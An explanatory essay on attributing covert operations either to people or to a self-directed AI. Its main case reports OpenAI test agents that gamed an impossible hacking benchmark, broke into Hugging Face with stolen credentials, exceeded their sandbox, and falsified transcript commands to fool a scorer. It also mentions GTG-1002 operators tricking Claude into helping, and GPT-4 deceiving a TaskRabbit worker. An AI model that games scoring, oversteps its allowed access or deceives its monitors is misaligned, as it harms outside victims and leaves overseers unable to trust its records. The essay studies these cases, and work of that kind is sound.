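Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials that were no longer valid. The two companies had already been in contact about the attack three days earlier, but neither had recognized the connection then.

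Luck also played a part. The July 19 alert was set off by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had contributed nothing to the break-in at Hugging Face. Earlier alerts had also led staff to misbehaving agents. On June 27, they found agents using Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call let the test continue. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI repaired Artifactory, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. A provider can therefore hold records that would identify the actor behind an incident without knowing that the incident occurred.

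Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own. It had the hostname, and some of the agents' early requests came directly from an OpenAI server. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs, including answers submitted to the test, from a third party's server that the agents had used as a base. Together, this evidence would have been a good reason to call OpenAI.

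It is unclear how much of this Hugging Face had understood by July 20. Its detailed timeline, which Schneier quotes, describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test. But according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face published the timeline on July 27, after OpenAI's admission, and OpenAI contributed to it.

A hostname identifies only a machine. An outsider might have hacked OpenAI's server, an employee might have misused it, or OpenAI might have ordered the theft. Hugging Face could not have ruled out these explanations without OpenAI's records.

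### What people ordered and what they did not

OpenAI ordered a test using ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do at their best. It also tried to keep the agents off the internet.

The best evidence about the agents' instructions comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. All or nearly all of the agents in the attack had started with ExploitGym tasks. Under their instructions, they could use only the specified flaw, and any other method would count as a failure.

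Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for other agents in Artifactory. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

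The agents' orders came from other agents. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent roughly 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents recruited volunteers for risky experiments, and at least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 25 joined at least partly because another agent had given them a job or a share of the work.

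An outsider who intercepted only these messages would have seen assignments, vetoes and instructions to wait, and could easily have mistaken them for a human organization's. Tracing an order back to its issuer would have led to another agent.

No person decided on the attack, so the agents both chose it and carried it out. This makes it the closest public case to a self-directed AI, although their underlying goal was a good score on a test that people had set. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended.

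Whether OpenAI is to blame is a separate question. Schneier asks why the company does not face charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 and that spread out of his control. One difference is that Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff ran a test and let it continue after a warning, which may have been negligent, but the agents came up with the plan to attack Hugging Face.

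### What the agents were after

In the first accounts, the models were trying to get the test's solutions. OpenAI announced this on July 21, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its timeline. But METR, which could read the models' reasoning, found that they focused more on how the test was scored.

| What the agents wanted from Hugging Face | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
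| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |

An agent could have several motives, so the numbers add up to more than 100. An AI model assigned the categories, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. They broke into another company largely to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

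Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out from the files that the agents opened. The early account of the motive was correct but incomplete, since most of the agents were also looking for solutions. But an investigator who has only the stolen files may have to settle for a plausible motive, and when the actor is of an unfamiliar kind, that motive may well be a human one.

### Records that the agents could alter

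Provider records established who was behind the attack, but the agents had tampered with some of them. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST".

METR found clear evidence of such falsified commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of its collection. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two claims are hard to reconcile because METR treats the transcripts it received as authoritative.

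The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the steps needed to set them up. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents' behavior rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people. The agents also made no apparent effort to falsify their written reasoning, which is the best evidence of why they acted. The records are therefore still good evidence in this case, though they would be less reliable if an AI were trying to hide from human investigators. METR also could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsifications.

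The records also had gaps. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI chose which dates to include and could redact the published report. The researchers could not run the main model themselves. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that stored it, but METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way.

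Even complete records would have been hard to read, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). METR relied on AI agents to analyze them, using free access worth about $400,000. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's code.

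One authentic message from a person ordering an attack is enough to show that a person was in charge, even if other records are missing. But investigators need nearly all the records to show that nobody gave such an order, since it could be in the missing part.

Suppose monitors recover 90 percent of an agent's records and find no order from a person. If a person gave exactly one order, and it was equally likely to be anywhere in the records, the monitors had a 10 percent chance of missing it. Finding no order is then 10 times as likely if nobody gave one as if somebody did. This is useful evidence, but if the odds that nobody gave an order were 1 to 1,000 before the search, they would still be only 1 to 100 after it. Orders tend to come at the beginning, so if the missing 10 percent is the agent's first day, finding no order in the rest may be almost no evidence that nobody gave one.

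The finding about Hugging Face is much stronger than this example because METR knew the agents' original task and could follow their reasoning from the test to the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results. This would help researchers whom companies invite in, but monitors who don't yet know which company to ask would still have to identify it.

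### Cases with people behind the machine

In three other well-known cases, an AI did much of the technical work on behalf of people.

| Case | Who decided on the operation | How this became known |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Human operators, probably for the Chinese state | The AI's provider investigated its own customers |
| PromptLock (2025) | University researchers | The researchers came forward |
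| JADEPUFFER (2026) | A person who chose the target | A security firm analyzed the attack |

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. The group's operators chose the targets. They posed as employees of a security firm carrying out legitimate tests, which persuaded Anthropic's model, Claude, to help. They also approved important steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that people made four to six critical decisions in each intrusion.

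Between those decisions, the victims' logs would have shown long stretches of activity that no person was directing step by step. A victim might reasonably have concluded that no human was involved. Anthropic knew that people were involved because it could read what the operators had typed.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Security researchers criticized its report because it did not explain the link to China and contained no internet addresses, file hashes or similar evidence that they could compare with their own data. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for both the claim that people were in charge and the claim about China. The criticism weakens the claim about China more, because a provider can see a customer's instructions directly but needs other evidence to connect that customer to a government.

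PromptLock shows how missing context can mislead analysts. In August 2025, the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write scripts that could search, copy and encrypt a victim's files. ESET had not seen it in a real attack and thought it might be a proof of concept, but many readers took it for a new criminal tool. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, where ESET's analysts found it.

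ESET was right about what PromptLock did, but the code alone could not show whether criminals or academics had written it. If the researchers who wrote it had kept quiet, it might have remained on lists of criminal malware.

In the JADEPUFFER case, Sysdig found that a person chose the target. This matters more for attribution than how many later steps the agent completed. If the agent had picked the target itself, the logs from the victim's server could have looked the same.

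### Who benefits?

Without a provider's help, investigators can start by asking who stood to gain. The Bitcoin address in JADEPUFFER's ransom note suggests a criminal who wanted money, but a self-directed AI might also need money. The address is most useful as a lead for blockchain analysts.

PromptLock's ransom instructions contained a Bitcoin address associated with Bitcoin's anonymous creator, so whoever wrote the program could not have collected a ransom. This was a good reason to doubt that anyone was using it to make money, but it doesn't prove that the program was research, since a criminal might have left a placeholder in an unfinished version.

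The Hugging Face intruders demanded no ransom and left the public models alone. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who noticed that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud services only as a simulation. They took material about tests of hacking ability, which would be valuable to an AI company that wanted a better score on those tests. Investigators who asked who benefited could therefore have been led to OpenAI, but also to the false conclusion that someone there had ordered the theft.

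### Do the goals make sense for a person?

A goal that no person could have would be strong evidence of an AI acting for itself, but such goals are hard to find. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought infrastructure or credentials, as most human intruders do. Money, computing power and access are useful for almost any purpose, so an AI and a criminal may pursue the same things for different reasons.

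Human behavior can also look pointless to someone who sees only part of it. An empty compound in the collapsed state might be a front for a smuggling network, a failed business or the project of an eccentric millionaire. Monitors may be unable to think why anyone would want it because they know too little about the area.

Goals that make sense only inside an AI test are better evidence. A spy or a thief would be unlikely to ignore customers' private data and look for flags and scoring rules, or to attack a stranger's software to complete an exercise, as the agent in the British AI Security Institute's test did. Such behavior points to an AI that has escaped from a test, though a person who wanted to cheat on the test might do some of the same things. A self-directed AI with no test to pass would not behave this way.

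### Can anyone negotiate with it or stop it?

Investigators may also learn something by contacting the operation. If whoever answers messages about a ransom lowers the price and delivers a working decryption key, they have some control over the operation. This used to be good evidence of a person, but AI agents can now bargain by email too, so it mostly shows that the operation can respond to an offer.

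A person who claims to be in charge could prove control by stopping all activity at a time investigators choose. This would be much harder to fake than a claim of responsibility, but it would not establish who ordered the operation. OpenAI could shut down its agents even though it had not told them to attack Hugging Face, and a company that rents out servers can stop a customer's program without knowing what it does.

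If the activity continues, a person may still be directing the machine but refusing to cooperate or no longer paying attention. A pause is just as ambiguous. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. An outside observer could have concluded that the people in charge had called off the attack. METR does not know why the agents stopped but thinks a process outside the agents' control probably ended their runs.

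Monitors can use all three questions more reliably to find a human principal than to rule one out. A payment that leads to a known criminal, or a person who can stop the operation on request, would greatly strengthen the case for human direction. Finding neither would be only weak evidence against it, because competent criminals and intelligence services work hard to avoid being found.

### When no provider is watching

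All of this becomes harder if the AI uses an open-weight model on hardware that it rents or owns. Hugging Face analyzed the attack this way after Anthropic's hosted models refused much of the work because the attack logs looked like requests for help with hacking. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers, so none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its systems. An attacker who runs an open-weight model this way gets the same privacy.

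The provider of a hosted model may have a customer's name, payment details and instructions. It can compare one customer's activity against many victims, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, and close the account. The developer of an open-weight model normally has none of this information once someone has downloaded the model, and can't switch off the copies. Even if monitors identified the exact model from its writing, they would have no provider to ask for logs.

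Some evidence may survive on the computers the agent used. Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack from logs the agents had left on the third party's server, and decoded most of the commands they had encrypted. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes another investigation that drew on recovered agent logs. Such logs can contain the instructions a person typed, so investigators might be able to tell from them, without the AI provider's help, that a person was directing the agent.

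Investigators would first have to find the computers and get access to them, and they would also have less reason to trust the logs. In OpenAI's test, agents could edit the logs inside their own containers, but OpenAI kept the main transcripts elsewhere, and some of the agents realized this. An AI that controlled its own server might hold the only copy of its instructions and could rewrite or delete it.

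The company that rents out the server would still have billing records and could turn the server off. Those records might lead to a person who set up the account, or to a front company that the AI had paid someone to register. Either way, they would not normally include what anyone had told the model to do.

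## Tracing hired intermediaries to whoever pays them

An operation that pays people to lease buildings, drive trucks or register companies creates witnesses. Investigators usually reach the lowest-ranking intermediary first, because that person was at the scene. They then try to learn who hired that person, who hired the recruiter, and so on up to the principal.

Suppose monitors find the driver who brought crates to the compound in the collapsed state. He can tell them how the client found him, what name the client gave, who else worked on the job and how the money arrived. He may lie to protect himself, or repeat a cover story he believes. His phone is often better evidence than his memory, because it holds the client's exact words, when each message was sent and from which account. Police with a warrant can seize the phone and sometimes recover deleted messages, but an outside monitor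 can only ask him to share its contents.

The original job offer can also help. A client who needed a driver in one town may have posted similar offers elsewhere under the same username, and other people who answered may remember more. A director named in a company register may be a nominee, someone paid to lend their name, but a nominee who serves several companies at least links them to each other.

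### Following the money

Informal cash services are harder to trace than bank transfers. The client gives money to a broker in one city, a second broker pays the driver in another, and the two brokers settle their debts later, so there may be no record of a payment from the client to the driver. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), observes that money moves quickly through cryptocurrency and such cash services, while legal cooperation between countries is slow. (RUSI is a British defense think tank.)

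The cryptocurrency Bitcoin has a public ledger, the blockchain, that records every payment between addresses but not the names of their owners. An address is like an account number that anyone can create without identification. One person may have hundreds, so analysts start by working out which addresses belong to the same owner.

Analysts' main rule for tracing cryptocurrency is to group addresses that fund the same payment. Spending from an address requires its private key, a secret number, so whoever made the payment probably controls all of those addresses. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, and a later one draws on B and C, analysts put all three in one group, even though A and C never appear together.

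Analysts can also use the change from a payment. Bitcoin comes in lumps that the owner has to spend whole. Someone who has a lump of 1 bitcoin and owes 0.3 sends 0.3 to the recipient and the rest, minus a fee, back to themselves, usually at a new address. If analysts can tell which part is the change, they can add the new address to the payer's group. This takes more guesswork, because the ledger doesn't show which part is change.

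The resulting groups of addresses have no names, but Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues showed in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013) how to identify the owners of some. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and noted which addresses the services used. Once they knew who owned one address in a group, they could assign the same owner to the rest.

Both rules can fail. Some services combine many customers' payments in one transaction, and an analyst who applied the main rule to such a transaction would group strangers together. Every later payment by any of them would then enlarge the group, much as one stray event can distort an activity cluster.

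If the client paid the driver in bitcoin, monitors could trace the payment from the driver's address back to the client's. Other addresses in the client's group might have sent similar sums on the same day each month, possibly as wages to other workers. Monitors could then estimate the size of the payroll without knowing who the employer was.

To get a name, investigators usually need records from an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges typically keep customers' coins in shared wallets and record who owns what in their own books, so the blockchain shows that money left the exchange but not which customer withdrew it. Many exchanges have to check customers' identity documents, so police with a court order can often get a name. Private analysts can trace the money as far as the exchange and then have to pass what they know to the police.

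The name on the exchange account may belong to another intermediary. If an AI had hired someone to open the account, the exchange would have that person's passport on file. An AI might also pay its workers directly with cryptocurrency it earned online, without using an exchange account of its own. Monitors could trace the coins to wherever the workers cashed them out, but this would identify the workers, whom the monitors might already know.

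### A compound near Accra

In 2019, a small nonprofit called Eliminating Barriers for the Liberation of Africa (EBLA) rented a walled compound near Accra, Ghana. CNN's *Russian election meddling is back* describes the 16 Ghanaians, mostly in their twenties, who worked there on phones that EBLA gave them. They posted about racism and police violence in the United States, and EBLA told them to post in the late afternoon and at night, when Americans were awake. One of them told CNN that she had no idea she would be working as a Russian troll. Facebook concluded that only some people in the operation knew what they were part of.

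The operation began around June 2019, and researchers, journalists and the social media companies jointly exposed it on March 12, 2020. *IRA in Ghana* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) credits Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University with the first link. The two had long studied the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company behind much of the trolling around the 2016 US election, and noticed a suspicious network of accounts.

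The accounts' location was easy to find. Some posts carried location tags from the suburbs of Accra, and Facebook's public information showed that people in Ghana managed many of the pages. This was good evidence that Ghanaians were posing as Americans, but monitors with nothing else to go on would probably have blamed the Ghanaians rather than whoever was paying them.

CNN learned more by talking to the staff. Their manager called himself Mr. Amara and said he was South African, but several of them had heard him speak Russian. His real name was Seth Wiredu, and he was a Ghanaian who lived in Russia. Facebook connected the accounts to networks it had removed in 2018 and attributed to the IRA. Its announcement, which Nimmo and colleagues quote, does not explain the connection, so outsiders have to trust Facebook on the most important step.

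Ghana's security services raided the compound on February 6, 2020, confiscated the phones and determined that EBLA's funds came from an anonymous source in a European country. Security sources later told CNN that all the money had come from Russia. Wiredu denied having Russian partners and said that he paid for EBLA out of his own income. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that he was later charged with money laundering.

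Other reporters eventually traced a document to Wiredu. *Africa's Ghost Reporters*, published by the American University in Bulgaria, describes how they noticed a string of digits in the field that records who last saved the file. The digits looked like a Russian phone number, and a reverse lookup gave Wiredu's name. An outsider could have made this link without special access, but it led only to the manager, whom CNN had already exposed, not to whoever paid him.

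### Saboteurs hired over Telegram

European countries expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) cites Western intelligence officials who say Russia now relies on people it can hire cheaply and abandon. Former recruiters for Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, look for Europeans with money problems who might commit sabotage.

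The best-documented British case began with a fire at a warehouse in Leyton, East London, on March 20, 2024. Its Ukrainian owner used it to send goods to Ukraine, including satellite internet terminals. Three weeks later, police arrested Dylan Earl. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*, detectives extracted 56 gigabytes of data from his phone, including 5,702 instant messages, and found that he had been in contact with Wagner through a Telegram account that used the names "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike".

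The messages also showed how Earl had assembled the group. According to Counter Terrorism Policing, he recruited a man named Reeves, who recruited his friend Mensah to start the fire. Earl had received his first target within days of contacting the Telegram account. BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK* reports that he was supposed to get £9,000 but received less because he went ahead before his handler approved the plan.

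Earl knew roughly whom he was working for, and boasted to his handler that he could be an excellent spy. It is less clear what the men he and Reeves hired knew. LBC, a British radio station, reports that the court heard they were "amateurs" who wanted money they never received. The judge found that the attack had a terrorist connection whether or not the perpetrators were aware of it. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, cites RUSI research that found some of the Ukrainian refugees Russia recruits for sabotage do not realize they are working for Moscow.

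Earl's messages led police to an account with links to Wagner. Without a link to a known group, the messages would have shown that Earl was taking orders but not from whom, because a username does not reveal who is typing. An AI could have written the handler's messages, and Earl would have had little reason to notice.

Many other cases have taken longer or remain unsolved. In February 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, updated its list of Russian-sponsored attacks. The update, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), added 41 incidents and named new perpetrators for attacks before the summer of 2025. German security agencies recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but The Moscow Times (2026) reports that conclusively identifying those responsible is still difficult.

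Investigators can also compare cases that police solved separately. *Russia’s low-level agents* collects data on 145 people who worked for Russia in Europe from 2022 to 2025 and uses network analysis to study how they were organized. A contact who appears in two apparently unrelated plots can link the plots, even if neither group of recruits has heard of the other. Monitors in the collapsed state could link cases in the same way, using a client's usernames and payment addresses.

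### Laptops in other people's homes

North Korea earns foreign currency by getting its IT workers remote jobs at ordinary Western companies under false identities. A worker who claims to live in the United States needs someone there to receive the company's laptop, keep it switched on and install software that lets him control it from abroad. A house with many such computers is called a laptop farm.

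Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona for about three years. She got involved in 2020, when a stranger on LinkedIn asked her to be the "US face" of a company. According to the US Justice Department, she helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies using the stolen identities of 68 Americans, and the scheme brought in over $17 million. Agents seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023, and a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. She had written to her contacts that she could go to prison for falsifying federal documents, so she knew that some of the work was illegal. This doesn't show that she knew it served the North Korean state.

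KnowBe4, a company that trains office workers to recognize cyberattacks, discovered its own fake employee much sooner. In July 2024, it hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. He began loading malware as soon as he received his laptop, and the company cut the machine off the same evening. It then shared its data with Mandiant and the FBI to confirm that he was a North Korean worker.

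The laptops were a weak point for North Korea because a company must ship each one to a real address. If six unrelated employers send computers to one house, a delivery company or the police can notice. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced that US authorities had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. An AI that wanted equipment delivered would also need addresses and people to sign for it. AI companies may see other parts of such schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a case study of IT workers in a deceptive employment scheme.

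### Researchers who worked for "Mia Clark"

The Social Research Center described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Someone using the name Mia Clark hired its researchers, paid their salaries and told them what to work on. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that Mia Clark was a false identity used by people in Russia, and named the operation after that identity.

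The researchers apparently worked in good faith, as OpenAI found no sign that they knew about the Russian connection (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). Readers checking for recycled propaganda would have found little wrong with much of this work. Elsewhere, the same operators forged leaked documents and posed as education officials in Peru.

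The operators revealed themselves by using ChatGPT for office work. They mostly used it to write reports to their superiors about what they had done, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They wrote to it in Russian, and they hid their location because OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia. A Polish article about one of their stunts appeared in early July 2026, so the operation ran for at least three months before OpenAI exposed it.

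OpenAI still did not name the organization responsible. The operators had claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the businesses of Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. They had also asked ChatGPT about Politology several times. But some of their reports took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims are weak evidence of a link to the network. OpenAI thought a separate Iranian campaign looked like the work of a company running influence operations for hire, but it could not identify the company or its client.

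The reports to superiors are more useful for judging whether an AI was responsible, because they are direct evidence that the operators answered to someone, which a self-directed AI would not. But investigators would need to check who received such reports, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also gave one another assignments.

The researchers could have revealed almost none of this. If an AI had been using the name Mia Clark, they might have given the same account of a client they knew only by name, who paid them and set their tasks.

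### What the last step required

In each of these cases, most of the evidence connecting the recruits to their principal came from someone with access that outside monitors don't have.

| Case | What the recruits knew | Time to discovery | Who had the decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll operation in Ghana | Some did not know that they were working for Russians | About nine months from the start | Facebook and Ghana's security services |
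| Arson in London | Earl knew; the others may not have | Three weeks from the fire to his arrest | Police, who seized his phone |
| Laptop farm in Arizona | Chapman knew that some of the work was illegal | About three years from the start | Federal agents, who searched her home |
| Research center in Latin America | Apparently nothing about Russia | At least three months from a known stunt | OpenAI, though it named no organization |

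Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they are not a random sample. Police publicize their successful prosecutions and technology companies publicize the accounts they remove, so solved cases are easy to find. Even so, open-source work was more useful for noticing a network and finding its local manager than for proving who paid him.

Leaks can give outsiders access they otherwise lack. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories, a group of investigative journalists, used leaked internal documents to report that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. Lautman describes this investigation and another from July, in which researchers found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions belonging to a man who coordinated Politology's work in the Central African Republic. Monitors who find AI-written messages in a country with a weak government should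 therefore consider a Russian influence network before considering an AI working for itself.

A self-directed AI would have no unhappy colleagues to leak documents showing who was in charge. The workers it hired could share their messages with it, but these would contain only what the AI had chosen to tell them. An employee of the company that provided the model or the servers might still leak the AI's logs.

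### Businesses and websites where AI hires people

AI systems have begun to hire people, although humans set up the best-known examples. In 2023, OpenAI reported an early experiment in which GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to block bots. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Researchers ran the exchange and carried out actions for the model, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

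The software engineer Alexander Liteplo created RentAHuman, the marketplace with hundreds of thousands of profiles, which opened in February 2026. People who register there know that an AI may hire them, because the site advertises this. It is much less clear how much work they get. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services that month and earned nothing in two days. The jobs he found were mostly publicity for AI companies, including a flower delivery to Anthropic that turned out to be a marketing stunt.

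Workers on such a site may also believe that an AI hired them when a person did. An agent may have posted the job and answered their questions, while its owner thought of the job, wrote the instructions and provided the money. A worker's statement that his client was an AI is therefore weak evidence about who decided on the job, just as the name of a social network for AI agents was weak evidence about who wrote its posts.

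In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. The company signed the lease and supplied the money. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. Andon Labs says some applicants did not realize at first that their interviewer was an AI. The two employees know their manager is an AI. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages human baristas.

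These businesses are better evidence than RentAHuman that an AI can manage people over time, because the employees work regular shifts instead of doing single errands. They don't show that an AI could recruit and keep a workforce in secret, because Andon Labs handles the legal side and staff who have a problem with Luna can go to a human. An investigator looking into the shop would soon find Andon Labs through the lease and employment contracts.

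The San Francisco interviews suggest that an applicant can speak with an AI employer and mistake it for a person, so monitors could not expect contractors to mention an AI.

### Do more recruits make the employer easier to find?

Detectives are no longer surprised by recruits who have never met their employer. If police in Germany arrested a young man whom a Telegram contact had paid to photograph a railway, they would suspect Russia, with good reason. His motive would do little to help them identify who paid him. RUSI's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) argues that people take these jobs for money and not for ideology, so they would work for anyone who paid. Monitors in the collapsed state would similarly suspect whichever government or smuggling network was known to hire people there.

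But an employer with many recruits is more exposed. Suppose each recruit has a 5 percent chance of coming to the monitors' attention and sharing his messages. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n recruits does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 percent for 10 recruits and 92 percent for 50. If a single broker hired all 50 and dealt with the client on their behalf, the chances would not be independent, and monitors would mainly need to reach the broker.

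The calculation gives the chance of discovering the operation, which is much higher than the chance of identifying its principal. Most recruits would know only a name and a payment schedule, but those with unusual jobs might know more. Someone has to sign the lease, receive the equipment or open an account at an exchange, and each job involves a company that keeps records. Monitors should look for these people first, even if the drivers are easier to find.

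The operations in Ghana and London also each had an intermediary who knew more than the people below him. Wiredu used a false name with his staff, and Earl was in direct contact with Wagner. If monitors questioned everyone up to the person who did the hiring and found that nobody had met or spoken to anyone above that person, this finding would be slightly more likely with an AI employer than with most human ones. But a careful intelligence service might also avoid such contact, and monitors could not be sure they had found the most senior intermediary.

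Large human operations also tend to be careless. Babel reports that working through intermediaries lets Russia operate cheaply and at scale but makes its operations less professional and less secret, and that most of the attacks have failed. An AI that hired amateurs could expect some of them to boast, quarrel over money or start work too early, as Earl did. Even if its own messages were flawless, it could not control what the people it hired told others.

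Monitors can start collecting evidence before they know who the employer is, by asking several recruits for copies of their messages, payment addresses and delivery papers while these still exist. In Ghana, the security services took the staff's phones, and the compound appeared abandoned when CNN visited two weeks later. Copies held by outside monitors could later help an exchange, an AI company or a police force find the account behind the payments, even if the monitors could not find it themselves.

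## A worked case: unexplained activity in a collapsed state

The following case is invented, including the firm and the town. Several kinds of monitor get evidence about the same operation, and no suspect has been set as the correct answer. The case can therefore show which suspect each monitor would choose and how that choice would change if they shared their evidence.

A firm called Norrel Services starts hiring in a port town in a collapsed state. It advertises on Facebook, interviews people by text and voice call, and hires 14 guards and nine clerks. None of them meets anyone from the firm. A local broker leases four ordinary buildings for it and has a satellite dish installed on each roof. The guards bring their own rifles. The clerks collect parcels, scan documents, keep a few dozen phones running and go home in the evening. The firm pays everyone on Fridays in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency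 that tracks the dollar.

Meanwhile, people in Europe and East Asia are losing money to fake investment websites, and researchers trace some of the fraudsters' messages to internet connections in the town. After 60 days, Norrel is still hiring. It has a professional website, answers emails promptly, and is registered in a country that doesn't publish the names of company owners. The militia that controls the port collects a fee from Norrel, as it does from every business in town.

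### What each monitor would make of it

| Monitor | Main evidence | Likely suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source investigators | Satellite images, job adverts | A criminal group running a scam compound |
| Blockchain analysts | Victims' payments, wages | A criminal group |
| Human rights investigators | Interviews with guards, contracts | A foreign state using a security company |
| UN expert panel | Witnesses, weapons, official letters | The militia that controls the port |
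| Security firm | Fraudulent messages and websites | Criminals with AI tools |

Open-source investigators would think of the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where gangs hold people and force them to commit online fraud. Myanmar Witness, a project that documents abuses in Myanmar, has identified more than 137 suspected sites in the country and the wider region since the 2021 coup. It used satellite images, victims' testimony, missing-person reports and incident records. The sites range from huge walled parks to single office blocks, and its full report (2026) sorts them into five types by architecture. Despite these differences, they all confine people, restrict their movements and keep them under surveillance.

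Other investigators have looked for supply routes and equipment. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least five new ferry crossings that appeared to supply the centers from Thailand. When Thailand cut the centers' electricity and internet in February 2025, the operators switched to satellite internet. Within two weeks, more than 1,000 Starlink dishes were visible on the roofs of one compound, KK Park, according to *The Monthly Roundup*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

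Norrel's buildings have satellite dishes and armed guards, and its adverts, like those for scam compounds, offer good pay for vague office work. But its clerks go home at night, and the main feature the known compounds share is that they confine their workers. Investigators could learn that the clerks go home by talking to one, but they might still suspect a scam center. DVB, a Burmese news outlet, reports that many of the newer compounds look like apartments, and Myanmar Witness notes that some people take the work willingly.

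Blockchain analysts would find that the victims' money and the clerks' wages pass through the same group of addresses, which is good evidence that the fraud pays for the buildings. They would reasonably label the whole group as a criminal business. Such labels have practical uses. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions that the US Justice Department seized $9 million in cryptocurrency from a scam network. But analysts trying to recover victims' money have little reason to ask whether anyone is getting rich from the fraud.

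Human rights investigators would start with the guards, and a recent case might lead them to suspect a foreign government. Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* describes how Colombian veterans came to fight in Sudan alongside the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army. One had signed a contract to guard oil facilities. Another was offered a job as a "security guard" in Libya, but a roster lists him as a driver in a 26-man combat platoon. A Colombian agency recruited the men. A company in Panama handled their wages and, according to the US Treasury, helped hide the link between the agency and the employer.

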